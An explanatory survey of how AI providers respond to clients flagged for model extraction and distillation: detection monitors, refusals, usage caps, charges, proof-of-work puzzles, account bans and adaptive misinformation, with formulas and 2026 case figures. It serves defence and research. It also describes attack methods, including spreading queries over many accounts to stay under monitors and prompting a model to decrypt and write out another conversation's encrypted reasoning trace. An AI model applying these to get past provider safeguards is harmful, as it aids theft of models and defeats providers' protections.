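# Responding to Clients Flagged for Model Extraction: Blocking, Degrading and Misleading Outputs

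## What happens after an extraction alarm

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. The attacker uses the same paid interface as any other customer and never sees the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or its training data. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) described the attack in general form and reported successful extractions from commercial machine-learning services.

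Researchers and providers have built monitors that search customer traffic for signs of extraction and raise an alarm when they find them. An alarm alone does not hinder the attacker, so the provider still has to decide how to respond to the flagged client. It can refuse requests or close the account, limit or charge for further queries, add noise to the answers, or send wrong ones.

### Copying a model through its answers

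*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) describes how an attacker with no collection of labelled dog pictures can clone a dog-breed classifier. The company that sells access to the classifier charges a small fee for each photograph and returns a list of breeds with a probability for each. The attacker uploads pictures of cats. The classifier has no category for cats, so it spreads its probabilities over the dog breeds. Once the attacker has stored enough pictures with their answers, he trains his own network, the clone, to give the same answers to the same pictures. The paper cites earlier attacks whose clones reached up to 99% of the accuracy of the model they copied.

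The cat photograph is an out-of-distribution query, an input unlike the data the developer trained the model to handle. Instead of using cats, an attacker with a few real dog photographs can alter them step by step to make as many synthetic queries as he can pay for.

With language models, the same procedure is called distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Distillation is legitimate if the teacher's owner permits it and extraction if not. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each record in such a campaign consists of a prompt and the model's response.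 The most valuable text is often the reasoning trace, which the model writes while working through a task, because, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains, a trace can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

### From a history of queries to an alarm

A single query rarely reveals extraction. Anthropic published an example of the kind of prompt its investigators kept finding, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business customer might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow skill.

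A stateful monitor detects extraction by scoring a client's history of queries and, in some designs, the answers too. When the score crosses a threshold set by the provider, the monitor raises an alarm, which flags the client internally as probably extracting the model.

Two early monitors give each client a score. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, designed one for decision trees on cloud services (machine learning as a service, or MLaaS). Its score, the "extraction status", is a percentage that estimates how much of the model a user could have learned from the answers so far. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, built one for neural networks. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a client's queries stop looking like natural traffic. PRADA needs about a hundred queries from a client before it can detect extraction.

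The provider's choice of alarm threshold affects both missed attacks and false alarms. On a classifier of traffic signs, Juuti and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.87 produced no false alarms but missed one of the four attacks they tested. Raising it to 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries, but also set off many alarms when a car innocently photographed the same sign repeatedly as it drove closer. A provider that responds to alarms will therefore sometimes act against honest customers.

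An alarm also necessarily arrives late, because the detector has to observe some queries first. On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA flagged two of the attacks after 120 to 140 queries, but a third only after 5,560. Juuti and colleagues did not worry about that delay because the attacker learned little from each query in the third attack. The attacker still keeps the answers he received before the alarm, so the provider's response can only affect later ones.

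A monitor that scores each account separately can miss users who collude. Kesarwani and colleagues simulated ten users attacking a decision tree at the same time. After 1,000 queries each, the extraction status was 28% for a single user, 51% for three users who pooled their answers, and 69% for five. A monitor with a 50% threshold would not have flagged any of these accounts individually, even though any three of them working together could already have reconstructed half the model by the monitor's own measure. For this reason, both their monitor and the systems that language-model providers now run try to score groups as well as individuals.

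### What the early monitors left open

Kesarwani and colleagues send the warning to the model's owner and do not prescribe blocking. They suggest that the owner could use the extraction status to price queries or decide how to package the model in a subscription. This is more a commercial suggestion than a security measure, and they did not test it.

Juuti and colleagues write that detection must lead to mitigation, and they suggest two methods. The first is to block the attacker's requests, which they expect to work when a model serves a single client on an isolated device. On a shared service, as they concede elsewhere in the paper, an attacker can evade their detector, PRADA, by spreading his queries over enough accounts. The second is to deceive the attacker by returning the second or third most likely class after an alarm instead of the top one, so that an image the model classifies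 as a 7 might come back as a 1. An attacker probing for the border between two classes would conclude that he had just crossed it, and his clone would learn a border in the wrong place. The paper discusses both countermeasures in a single paragraph, and its experiments measure how reliably and quickly PRADA detects attacks without testing either countermeasure.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, still described monitoring defences as systems that issue an alert at a preset threshold. They thought this unreliable because it depends heavily on choosing the threshold well, and proposed using the monitor's estimate to set the amount of noise in each answer.

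Research on language models also treats detection and response separately. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences. They grade query detectors, including PRADA, on how well they tell batches of extraction queries from ordinary ones. They grade methods that modify the model's text to hinder copying on how much worse the resulting clone performs. Both measures are sensible, but a detector can score well on the first without stopping an attacker from collecting a single record. The benchmark's standard budget of 1,000 queries is also far smaller than the number used in the campaigns Anthropic describes.

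At a company, people may review an alarm before the company responds. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its team handles misuse by detecting suspicious activity, investigating it, attributing it to someone where the evidence allows, and then banning the accounts. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French article on the company's newer defences, reports its claim that it sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after a distillation campaign begins.

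### The choices in a response

A provider can respond to a single query, an account or a group of linked accounts. Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence acts on single queries, keeping no history and giving a wrong prediction whenever an input looks out-of-distribution. PRADA flags accounts. Acting on single accounts is too narrow against large campaigns, because according to Anthropic one proxy service (a reseller of access to models) ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each banned account with a new one. Acting on the whole group affects more of the attacker's traffic, but it also affects any honest customer whom the provider has wrongly linked to the group. Proxy services make that mistake easier by mixing distillation traffic with unrelated requests.

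A provider must also decide how much to reveal to the client. With a visible response, such as a refusal or a ban, the client is told or notices at once. A covert response makes the answers worse while the service still appears normal, in the hope that the attacker will keep paying for records that will spoil the clone.

Alarms are sometimes mistaken, so it matters whether a response can be reversed. A provider can lift a ban or refund a charge, and the customer has lost some time. It can also stop sending wrong answers, but by then an honest customer may have acted on one without knowing it was wrong.

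Finally, a response can be all-or-nothing or can grow with suspicion. An all-or-nothing response depends entirely on the threshold, since a client just below it gets full service and one just above it gets none. If an owner instead priced queries by extraction status, as Kesarwani and colleagues suggest, their single user at 28% would pay somewhat more than a newcomer, and a group at 69% would pay a good deal more. However, a graded response lets an attacker under mild suspicion keep collecting answers that are nearly as good as before.

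| Response | Acts on | Visible or covert | Reversible | All-or-nothing or graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | A query | Visible | Yes, the provider can answer later | All-or-nothing |
| Banning | An account or a linked group | Visible | Yes, after a review | All-or-nothing |
| Rationing queries | An account or a linked group | Visible once the client reaches the limit | Yes | Graded |
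| Charging more | An account or group, or a blocked request | Visible on the bill | Yes, by refund | Graded if the price follows the score |
| Adding noise to answers | An account or a linked group | Covert | Only for future answers | Graded |
| Giving wrong predictions | A query or a flagged account | Covert | Only for future answers | Mostly all-or-nothing |
| Degrading or misleading text | A query, an account or a linked group | Covert | Only for future answers | Either, depending on the method |

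Some of these entries depend on how a provider carries out the response. Added noise, for example, would be visible to clients if the company announced it. Kariyappa and Qureshi's system also shifts gradually from right to wrong predictions as an input looks less familiar, rather than switching at a single point. The general pattern is more certain than the individual entries. The responses a provider can undo are the ones the client can see, because clients can complain about a refusal they know about but won't appeal a wrong answer that looks right.

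### Triggered and always-on defences

All the responses in the table are triggered, in that they begin when a monitor or a filter has found something suspicious. Always-on defences apply to every client from the first query. OpenAI's handling of reasoning traces is an example: users normally see a summary of the model's reasoning and never the exact trace, whoever they are. Prediction Poisoning, a defence for classifiers that Kariyappa and Qureshi compare with their own, alters every answer by the formula

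y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · η

where f(x) is the model's true list of probabilities for the input x, and η is a false list computed to push the training of a clone in the wrong direction. The weight α sets how much of the false list goes into the answer y′. *MISLEADER*, a more recent defence, likewise does without any test for out-of-distribution queries; *MISLEADER* (2025) presents this as an advantage where nothing restricts what attackers may send.

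An always-on defence covers the early queries that a monitor has to let through, and it has no threshold for an attacker to stay under. But it affects every customer. A larger α harms the clone more but also gives honest users more wrong answers, so the provider can raise it only as far as those users will tolerate. Defences mild enough to leave the top answer intact tend to achieve little. Juuti and colleagues found that returning only the class name, without the probabilities, had almost no effect on how often the clone agreed with the original. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that an attacker can remove small perturbations by keeping only the most probable class.

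Responses triggered by an alarm can be much harsher than those applied to every client, since few honest customers should encounter them. But they only work if the detector flags the attacker. Tests in *D-ADD* show that PRADA is insensitive to several later attacks, including KnockoffNets, which queries a model with whatever unrelated images the attacker has. The man with the cat photographs is using that method, so PRADA would probably never have flagged him, and no response that depends on its alarm would have affected his clone.

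Providers now combine responses to alarms with restrictions that apply without one. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic has some restrictions of the second kind. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can access its reasoning trace, and API accounts opened since 31 August 2026 can no longer edit certain parts of the earlier context when they use two other recent models. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning, and bans linked accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. This is Anthropic's own measurement and covers all the methods together, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from responding to alarms and how much from the restrictions that apply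 without one.

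## Blocking, banning and rationing flagged clients

Visible responses range from refusing a single request to closing thousands of linked accounts at once. Anthropic and OpenAI described most of them in reports published in 2026 about campaigns against their models. None of these responses recovers the usable records an attacker already has, meaning queries stored with answers good enough to train a clone on.

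### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, which suggested that someone was spreading requests across them to get more through unnoticed. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of various types, which made them harder to recognise as a single operation.

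Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says that early detection let it follow the campaign from data collection to the launch of the model trained on that data. A provider that bans accounts at the first alarm gives up this kind of evidence. But the attacker keeps collecting data while the provider watches, and Anthropic gave no date for closing the accounts.

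OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt in July to extract reasoning traces. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, a news-agency account of the post, the activity began at low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. Its investigators then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users. The company says it had fully disrupted the cluster by 28 July.

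CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports instead that the number of suspicious users had climbed to 15,000 by 28 July. That would mean the attackers added some 11,000 accounts in three days, whereas the agency says OpenAI searched more widely and found accounts it had missed. The agency's version is probably more reliable because it is more specific about where the number came from.

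OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but said it did not know whether a single actor was behind all of it. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for the attribution. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The same article says Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

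Dividing the requests by the accounts shows how thinly some of these campaigns spread their traffic:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, reported by Anthropic in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Moonshot's part of that total | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Over 3,400 |
| Moonshot's relay, ten days, reported by Anthropic in September | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
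| OpenAI's spike of 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

These are averages, and the OpenAI row counts only requests that matched the extraction pattern, so the same users may have sent others. But the average account in the last two campaigns sent fewer suspicious requests than the roughly 100 queries PRADA needs. To respond to such accounts, a provider has to recognise either individual requests as suspicious or the links between accounts.

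### Refusing a request

A refusal stops one request. The provider usually refuses because of something in the request or in the answer the model has begun to write, so it doesn't need the account's history. The client sees an error, a message declining the request, or an answer that breaks off. The attacker loses that one answer but keeps the account and the data already collected through it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both concentrate on protecting reasoning traces. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Two-stage classifiers usually run a fast check on all traffic, then a slower, more accurate one on whatever the first check flags. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI added checks that hold back streamed output (text the client receives while the model is still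 writing) if it might expose reasoning.

Such filters have to catch requests like those in the July campaign. OpenAI encrypts the exact reasoning trace and gives it to the client as an unreadable block, which the client returns with each new request so that OpenAI does not have to store it. The operators copied an encrypted block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt it and write it out in plain text. They did not have to break the encryption, because the model could already read the block and they only had to get it to repeat the contents.

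Independent researchers tested a variant in early July and described it in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. According to Tom's Hardware, they took encrypted reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's frontier models and gave it to a corresponding weaker model, which wrote it out. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks.

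OpenAI also closed the pathway that let someone with another user's encrypted reasoning replay it and recover its contents. Unlike a refusal or a ban, this fix affects data the attacker already holds. An attacker with thousands of accounts looks to the provider like thousands of users, and he may have saved encrypted blocks from accounts he has since lost. While the pathway is open, he can use a new account to have the model transcribe those blocks. Closing it makes the blocks he has not yet transcribed much less useful, though he keeps the traces he has already recovered.

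OpenAI has published results from one internal test of its stronger protections, in which automated attackers that adapted their methods tried to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. OpenAI reports that their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against the later GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The test doesn't show how much refusals alone contributed, because the model changed along with the safeguards, and the updated safeguards include model training as well as classifiers and API protections. For the July campaign, OpenAI gave no success rate and said only that the extraction attempts were "not necessarily successful".

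Refusals are less useful against distillation from ordinary answers. The data-analyst prompt that Anthropic published is not suspicious by itself, unlike a request to decrypt a block of hidden reasoning, so a filter strict enough to refuse it would also refuse requests from many paying customers. Attackers also learn from a refusal which wording failed.

### Answering with a weaker model

A provider can pass a suspicious request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. An honest customer flagged by mistake still gets an answer, so the mistake harms them less than a refusal would. An attacker also gets an answer, but a clone trained on it learns to imitate the weaker model.

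A provider can switch a flagged client to another model openly or covertly. An attacker who is told of the switch can discard the affected records or send the request again from another account, while one who isn't told may train on them without knowing where they came from. Accounts of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, differ on whether the client can see when the company intervenes against a distillation attempt. The system card, the technical document published with the model, implies that the client can, while the news site Techzine described a concealed intervention. The system card is the better authority because it is the developer's own description, so Fable 5 belongs with the visible responses.

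A weaker model's answers may still be useful to an attacker. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, lists the models that each accused company distilled. The lists include small, cheap models such as GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 alongside the flagships. If the lists are right, switching flagged clients to a weaker model lowers the quality of the attacker's data without making it useless.

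Switching a suspicious conversation to a weaker model could also expose the stronger model's hidden reasoning. In July, researchers recovered a frontier model's reasoning by giving its encrypted trace to a weaker model. A provider could enable the same attack if it switches models with the encrypted reasoning still attached. To prevent this, the provider needs to remove the reasoning before switching or give the weaker model the same protections as the stronger one. OpenAI says it has strengthened protections for hidden reasoning across its model families.

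### Capping use

A cap leaves the account open but limits how much the client can ask in a given period. A provider can apply one because the query volume looks suspicious or because a classifier keeps blocking the client's requests. Clients learn about the cap when they reach it. They keep all the records they have collected and can continue collecting more at the permitted rate.

Anthropic caps usage by persistent abusers, according to The Tribune, and OpenAI restricted some of the fraudulent accounts it found in July instead of banning them. The US agencies recommend that companies monitor how much each subscription is used, and watch for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum and single accounts with the throughput of a whole enterprise. They recommend this because, they write, the accused companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing each one across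 a team of developers. A subscription has a fixed price, so each record costs less when the team makes more requests, and a cap limits that saving.

A per-account cap works less well the more accounts the attacker has. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February, Moonshot made over 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts. If Anthropic had limited each account to 100 exchanges over the whole campaign, Moonshot would have needed about 34,000 accounts. But in the ten-day relay that Anthropic described in September, Moonshot's accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day each. A cap low enough to slow that campaign would also cut off ordinary customers partway through the day.

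Caps therefore work against traffic concentrated in a few accounts, but they encourage attackers to spread it across more. They are still useful alongside other responses, because more accounts give the provider more sign-ups to check and more links between them to find.

### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September 2026. The Tribune lists these charges with bans and caps as ways to restrict persistent abusers. The client gets no answer and sees the charge on the bill, but an attacker keeps anything already obtained.

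When refusals are free, an attacker can send one variation of a prompt after another until something gets past the filter, and pay only for the one that works. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic has made it harder to probe Claude's protected reasoning repeatedly through proxy networks. Charging for failures makes such probing more expensive, and the amount depends on how good the filter is. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and that the provider charges the same for a blocked request as for an answered one. The attacker then needs 1/p attempts on average for each success, so each trace costs him

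c / p

The two success rates from OpenAI's internal test can illustrate this, although they come from a different company and may not describe single requests. If blocked requests are charged for, a trace costs 1.9 times the price of one request at a 54% success rate and 500 times that price at 0.2%. The charge therefore adds much more to the cost of a trace when the filter blocks nearly every attempt than when it lets about half through.

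Charging for blocked requests also works only if the attacker pays his bills. Anthropic says distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and startups, and it has tightened verification there. If a programme includes free or discounted use, the charge may only use up credit that the attacker never paid for. And when the classifier blocks an honest customer's request by mistake, he pays for an answer he didn't get, unless he notices and asks for a refund.

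### Making suspicious clients compute

A provider can also demand computing time instead of money. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a server that makes the client solve a puzzle before each batch of answers. The puzzle takes longer the more the client seems to have learned about the model. Every client gets one, so the scheme has no alarm threshold, and ordinary users should find theirs easy. The puzzles don't reduce the accuracy of the answers.

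The puzzle is a version of HashCash, the scheme behind Bitcoin mining. The server sends a string of characters, and the client has to find a suffix such that a hash function, applied to the string and suffix together, gives a result beginning with a set number of zeros. The client can only find one by trying suffixes, while the server can check a solution with a single calculation. If the result has to begin with k zero bits, the client needs

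2^k

attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The original HashCash counted hexadecimal digits, each worth four bits, which made the steps too coarse. Five leading zeros usually took under a second, six could take 20 seconds or more, and seven up to 511 seconds. Dziedzic and colleagues counted single bits to control the delay more finely.

To decide how hard a puzzle should be, the provider trains many models on parts of its training data (250 for the handwritten-digit experiments) and has them vote on each query. If nearly all of them predict the same class, the answer reveals little about the data and the query gets a low privacy cost, while a split vote gives it a higher one. Pictures unlike the training data tend to split the vote, so an attacker who queries with unrelated images quickly accumulates a high privacy cost.

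The provider adds up these costs for each account and compares the total with what an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries. The difference, x, determines the time the next puzzle should take through a function such as

f(x) = a^x

with a set to 1.0075 in the experiments. Dziedzic and colleagues chose that value to keep an ordinary user's total time below twice what it had been. A second formula converts the time into a number of zero bits.

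They tested the scheme on image classifiers, including one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10). In the table, the ordinary user sends pictures of the kind the classifier is meant for, in random order. The KnockoffNets attacker sends unrelated pictures. The MixMatch attacker has pictures of the right kind and also trains on extra ones the model never labelled.

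| Classifier and client | Queries | Time without puzzles (seconds) | Time with puzzles (seconds) | Accuracy of a clone trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary user | 10,000 | 73.6 | 83.9 | 98.4% |
| Digits, KnockoffNets | 10,000 | 73.6 | 21,283 | 98.7% |
| Digits, MixMatch | 8,000 | 58.9 | 67.1 | 99.5% |
| Photographs, ordinary user | 9,000 | 148.3 | 182.4 | 65.7% |
| Photographs, KnockoffNets | 30,000 | 494.4 | 86,185 | 87.8% |
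| Photographs, MixMatch | 8,000 | 131.8 | 163 | 91.7% |

On the digit classifier, the puzzles made KnockoffNets about 290 times slower, while ordinary users waited 14% longer. That difference is impressive, but the absolute delay is less so. The attacker spent about six hours on puzzles to copy the digit classifier and about a day to copy the photograph classifier. Anyone willing to leave a computer running that long would get unaltered answers. The provider could make the puzzles harder by raising *a*, but ordinary users would also wait longer.

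MixMatch is the more serious problem. It produced the best clones in the table, and the defense hindered it little more than an ordinary user because it sent the same kind of pictures. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that an attacker may be unable to collect enough suitable pictures. That difficulty may protect a model trained on hospital scans, but it will not protect a dog classifier, because pictures of dogs are easy to collect.

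The researchers also tested the defence against attackers who knew about it. One attacker chose queries on which the model would probably be confident, to keep the privacy cost low. This lowered the privacy cost, but in most cases it also made his clone less accurate, because those queries revealed the least about the model.

Attackers can also weaken this defence by using multiple accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that an attacker would still have to solve puzzles on every account. But the running total that sets the difficulty restarts with each new account, so an attacker who sends four requests from each would hardly see the difficulty rise. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty for each query separately in that case, but leave building and testing this to future work. Language-model providers would also need another way to measure how much an answer gives away,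 since training 250 large language models to take a vote is hardly practical.

### Suspending an account

A suspension or ban ends the client's access through one account. Providers usually act on the account's history or an investigator's decision, and the client finds out when he can no longer log in or his requests fail. An attacker loses any remaining credit and has to find another account, but he keeps all the records he has already collected.

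The accuracy of the clone an attacker can train on the records he collects depends on how quickly his attack learns. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) compares clones of an undefended service with clones of a service protected by a monitoring defence, against which the attacker could make as many queries as he liked. On a classifier of traffic signs, one attack with synthetic images produced a clone with 13.6% accuracy against the defence. Without the defence, the same attack reached 64.1% after 10,000 queries and 84.5% after 100,000. On a classifier of clothing pictures, an attack that selects the images with the least certain predictions reached 54.2% with the defence and 80.0% after 10,000 queries without it.

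Other attacks lost very little accuracy. One that makes small, calculated changes to images produced a clone of a clothing classifier with 63.1% accuracy against the defence, compared with 62.2% after 10,000 undefended queries and 68.7% after 100,000. More queries improved this clone only slightly, so cutting the attack short would not have reduced its accuracy much either.

Speed matters for the same reason. Moonshot's ten-day relay averaged about 1,250 requests an hour. If Anthropic had banned the whole network within two hours, as it says it sometimes does with accounts, Moonshot would have sent about 2,500 requests instead of almost 300,000. OpenAI took almost four weeks from the first observed activity to complete its disruption, although volume was low for most of that time. It took about four days from the first spike on 24 July.

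Attackers usually respond to a ban by opening another account. Zhang, Chen and Wagner's *SEAT* (2021) examines this for image classifiers. Its detector looks for accounts whose queries resemble one another in ways typical of extraction, and the provider closes those accounts. Even against attackers who adapted to the detector, SEAT raised the cost of extraction by a factor of between 3.8 and 16. That is a real obstacle for someone who has to create each account by hand, but a proxy service that already runs 20,000 accounts may be able to afford even a sixteenfold increase, depending on what each new account costs.

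### Removing a network of accounts

The most severe visible response is to close all the accounts that seem to belong to one operation. Providers do this when evidence links the accounts, such as shared payment methods or internet addresses, synchronised timing, or the same unusual prompts. Each client sees an ordinary ban, but thousands are banned at once. The attacker keeps his records but loses the spare accounts he would have switched to.

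OpenAI's disruption in July was a response of this kind. Investigators began with the 4,000 users behind the spike and used the pattern in their prompts to find the larger cluster. OpenAI banned and restricted accounts, tightened sign-up controls and widened its monitoring for related networks. It also worked with outside providers, because some of the activity had come through their services. Anthropic said in its October statement that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation campaigns.

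Attackers have prepared for blocking. Anthropic describes proxy networks that spread traffic across its own interface and third-party cloud platforms, so that closing one part does not stop the rest. The advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI reports that the accused companies switch automatically to another pathway when a provider blocks one. Some of these pathways are aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one interface and, according to the agencies, automatically obscure the details that would identify the user. The provider may then see only the aggregator, which also has honest customers.

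Sharing evidence can close some of these gaps. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. OpenAI shared its findings with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and with government. It is also working to extend the protections on its own products to the versions of its models that partners host. Without them, an attacker OpenAI had banned could continue at a partner.

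Bans have not stopped distillation so far, if the agencies are right about who is doing it. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek* reports an earlier round of blocking in the autumn of 2024. The agencies list GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled. If the blocked accounts were DeepSeek's, which was only suspected, the company seems to have found others.

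An attacker can also avoid using his own accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign actors have bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Those people may be customers with ordinary usage, in which case a monitor has no reason to flag them and there is no network of accounts to remove.

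Removing networks of fraudulent accounts costs the provider money, since many of these accounts pay for what they use. Anthropic acknowledges that it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A smaller company might find such losses harder to accept.

### How much data the new measures stopped

Anthropic estimates that distillers now extract 90 to 99% less data, measured in reasoning tokens, according to The Straits Times. This estimate covers the combined effect of bans, caps, charges, the two-stage classifier and the controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, so it does not measure the effect of bans alone.

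The controls on reasoning data could account for much of the drop, since they apply even to accounts that no monitor has flagged. The researchers who extracted traces in July found their attacks blocked after the companies responded to their report, with no mention of a ban. Bans may matter more for limiting how many attempts an attacker can make while looking for a new method.

The figure also leaves out ordinary answers. If a distiller gave up on reasoning traces and collected millions of final answers instead, this would appear in the figure as a success for Anthropic, although he could still train a clone on those answers. OpenAI's internal study of distillation uses final answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions as its baseline, because those are what a normal user can see. Anthropic can only count the extraction it knows about, so the total omits any campaign that evades its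 detectors.

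## Adaptive misinformation for suspicious queries

Adaptive Misinformation, which Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed in 2019, makes many of the records an attacker collects false, whereas bans, caps and charges limit how many the attacker can collect. The provider runs two networks. The real classifier handles images similar to its training data, and a second network, trained to give wrong answers, handles all others. In both cases the client receives an ordinary-looking list of probabilities.

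Adaptive misinformation requires a model that gives a probability for each category in a fixed list. It therefore suits image classifiers, on which researchers tested it and its successors between 2019 and 2025, but not language models, which write free text.

### Detecting an unfamiliar picture

A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In a classifier that identifies dog breeds, the highest probability is usually larger for a dog than for a cat, because the classifier spreads the cat's probabilities over the breeds.

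Kariyappa and Qureshi tested this on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. They compared ordinary test pictures with queries from two attacks. KnockoffNets sends unrelated photographs, while Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA) alters a few real pictures in the direction that most increases the current clone's error. The highest probability the classifier gave to any category was usually high for the test pictures and lower for both attacks.

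Their detector therefore uses that one number. If y_i is the probability for category i and τ is a threshold, the detector treats an input as familiar when

max_i y_i > τ

and as out-of-distribution otherwise.

Neural networks sometimes give confident answers about pictures unlike anything in their training data, and a confident answer would let a cat through. Kariyappa and Qureshi try to prevent this with outlier exposure. During training, the developer mixes in unrelated pictures and penalises the classifier for favouring any category on them. Training then minimises

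L(f(x), y) + λ · L(f(x′), U)

where x is an ordinary training picture, y its correct category and x′ an unrelated picture. L measures the error of an answer. U is a list that gives every category the same probability, so a classifier with four breeds should answer 25% for each when it receives a cat. The weight λ sets how much the unrelated pictures count.

A higher τ catches more of the attacker's pictures, but also more from honest users. Kariyappa and Qureshi mistakenly describe the opposite effect in their text, but their formula is clear. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which presents a later extraction attack, supports the formula with tests on CIFAR-10. As the threshold rose, the defended classifier's accuracy fell from 91.56% with no defence to 85.14% at the strictest setting.

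### Training a network to be wrong

Ordinary training raises the probability that a network gives to the correct category. For the misinformation model, f̂, the developer uses the same labelled pictures but minimises the reverse cross-entropy:

−log(1 − f̂(x)_y)

Here f̂(x)_y is the probability that the misinformation model assigns to the correct category y. The loss is 2.30 if the model assigns 90% probability to the right breed, and 0.11 if it assigns 10%. Training therefore moves probability away from the right answer, without specifying which wrong answer should receive it.

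The provider has to run this extra network alongside the real one. Kariyappa and Qureshi put the total computation at less than twice that of an undefended classifier.

### One photograph through the switch

The provider sends the client a weighted mixture of the two lists:

y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x)

The weight α on the false list depends on how far the real classifier's highest probability, y_max, lies from the threshold:

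α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν · (y_max − τ)))

The constant ν sets how sharply the answer changes near the threshold. Kariyappa and Qureshi used 1,000 in all their experiments.

Suppose a classifier knows three breeds, the threshold is 0.600, and an attacker uploads a cat. The real classifier gives its highest probability, 0.599, to beagle. The difference from the threshold is −0.001, which ν multiplies to −1, so

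α = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.731

The provider takes 26.9% of each true probability and 73.1% of each false one:

| Breed | Real classifier | Misinformation model | Answer sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 0.599 | 0.050 | 0.198 |
| Pug | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.190 |
| Husky | 0.101 | 0.800 | 0.612 |

The attacker records a probable husky, although the real classifier had favoured beagle.

This cat's highest probability was almost exactly at the threshold. If it had been 0.590, α would have been 0.99995 and the attacker would have received almost purely the false list. At 0.610, he would have received the true one. With ν at 1,000, α moves from 1% to 99% over a band less than one percentage point wide, so nearly every query gets either the true list or the false one.

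### Why the false answer should not resemble the true one

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, use the same kind of mixture but apply it to every client and every query. They chose not to use a detector because detectors rely on strong assumptions about how attackers choose their queries. Altering each answer independently needs no such assumptions, and an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts.

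They choose the false part of the mixture by considering how a clone learns. For each record, the attacker's training program computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the clone's parameters so that its answer moves closer to the recorded one. Prediction Poisoning looks for the altered answer ỹ whose gradient points as far as possible from the gradient of the true answer y:

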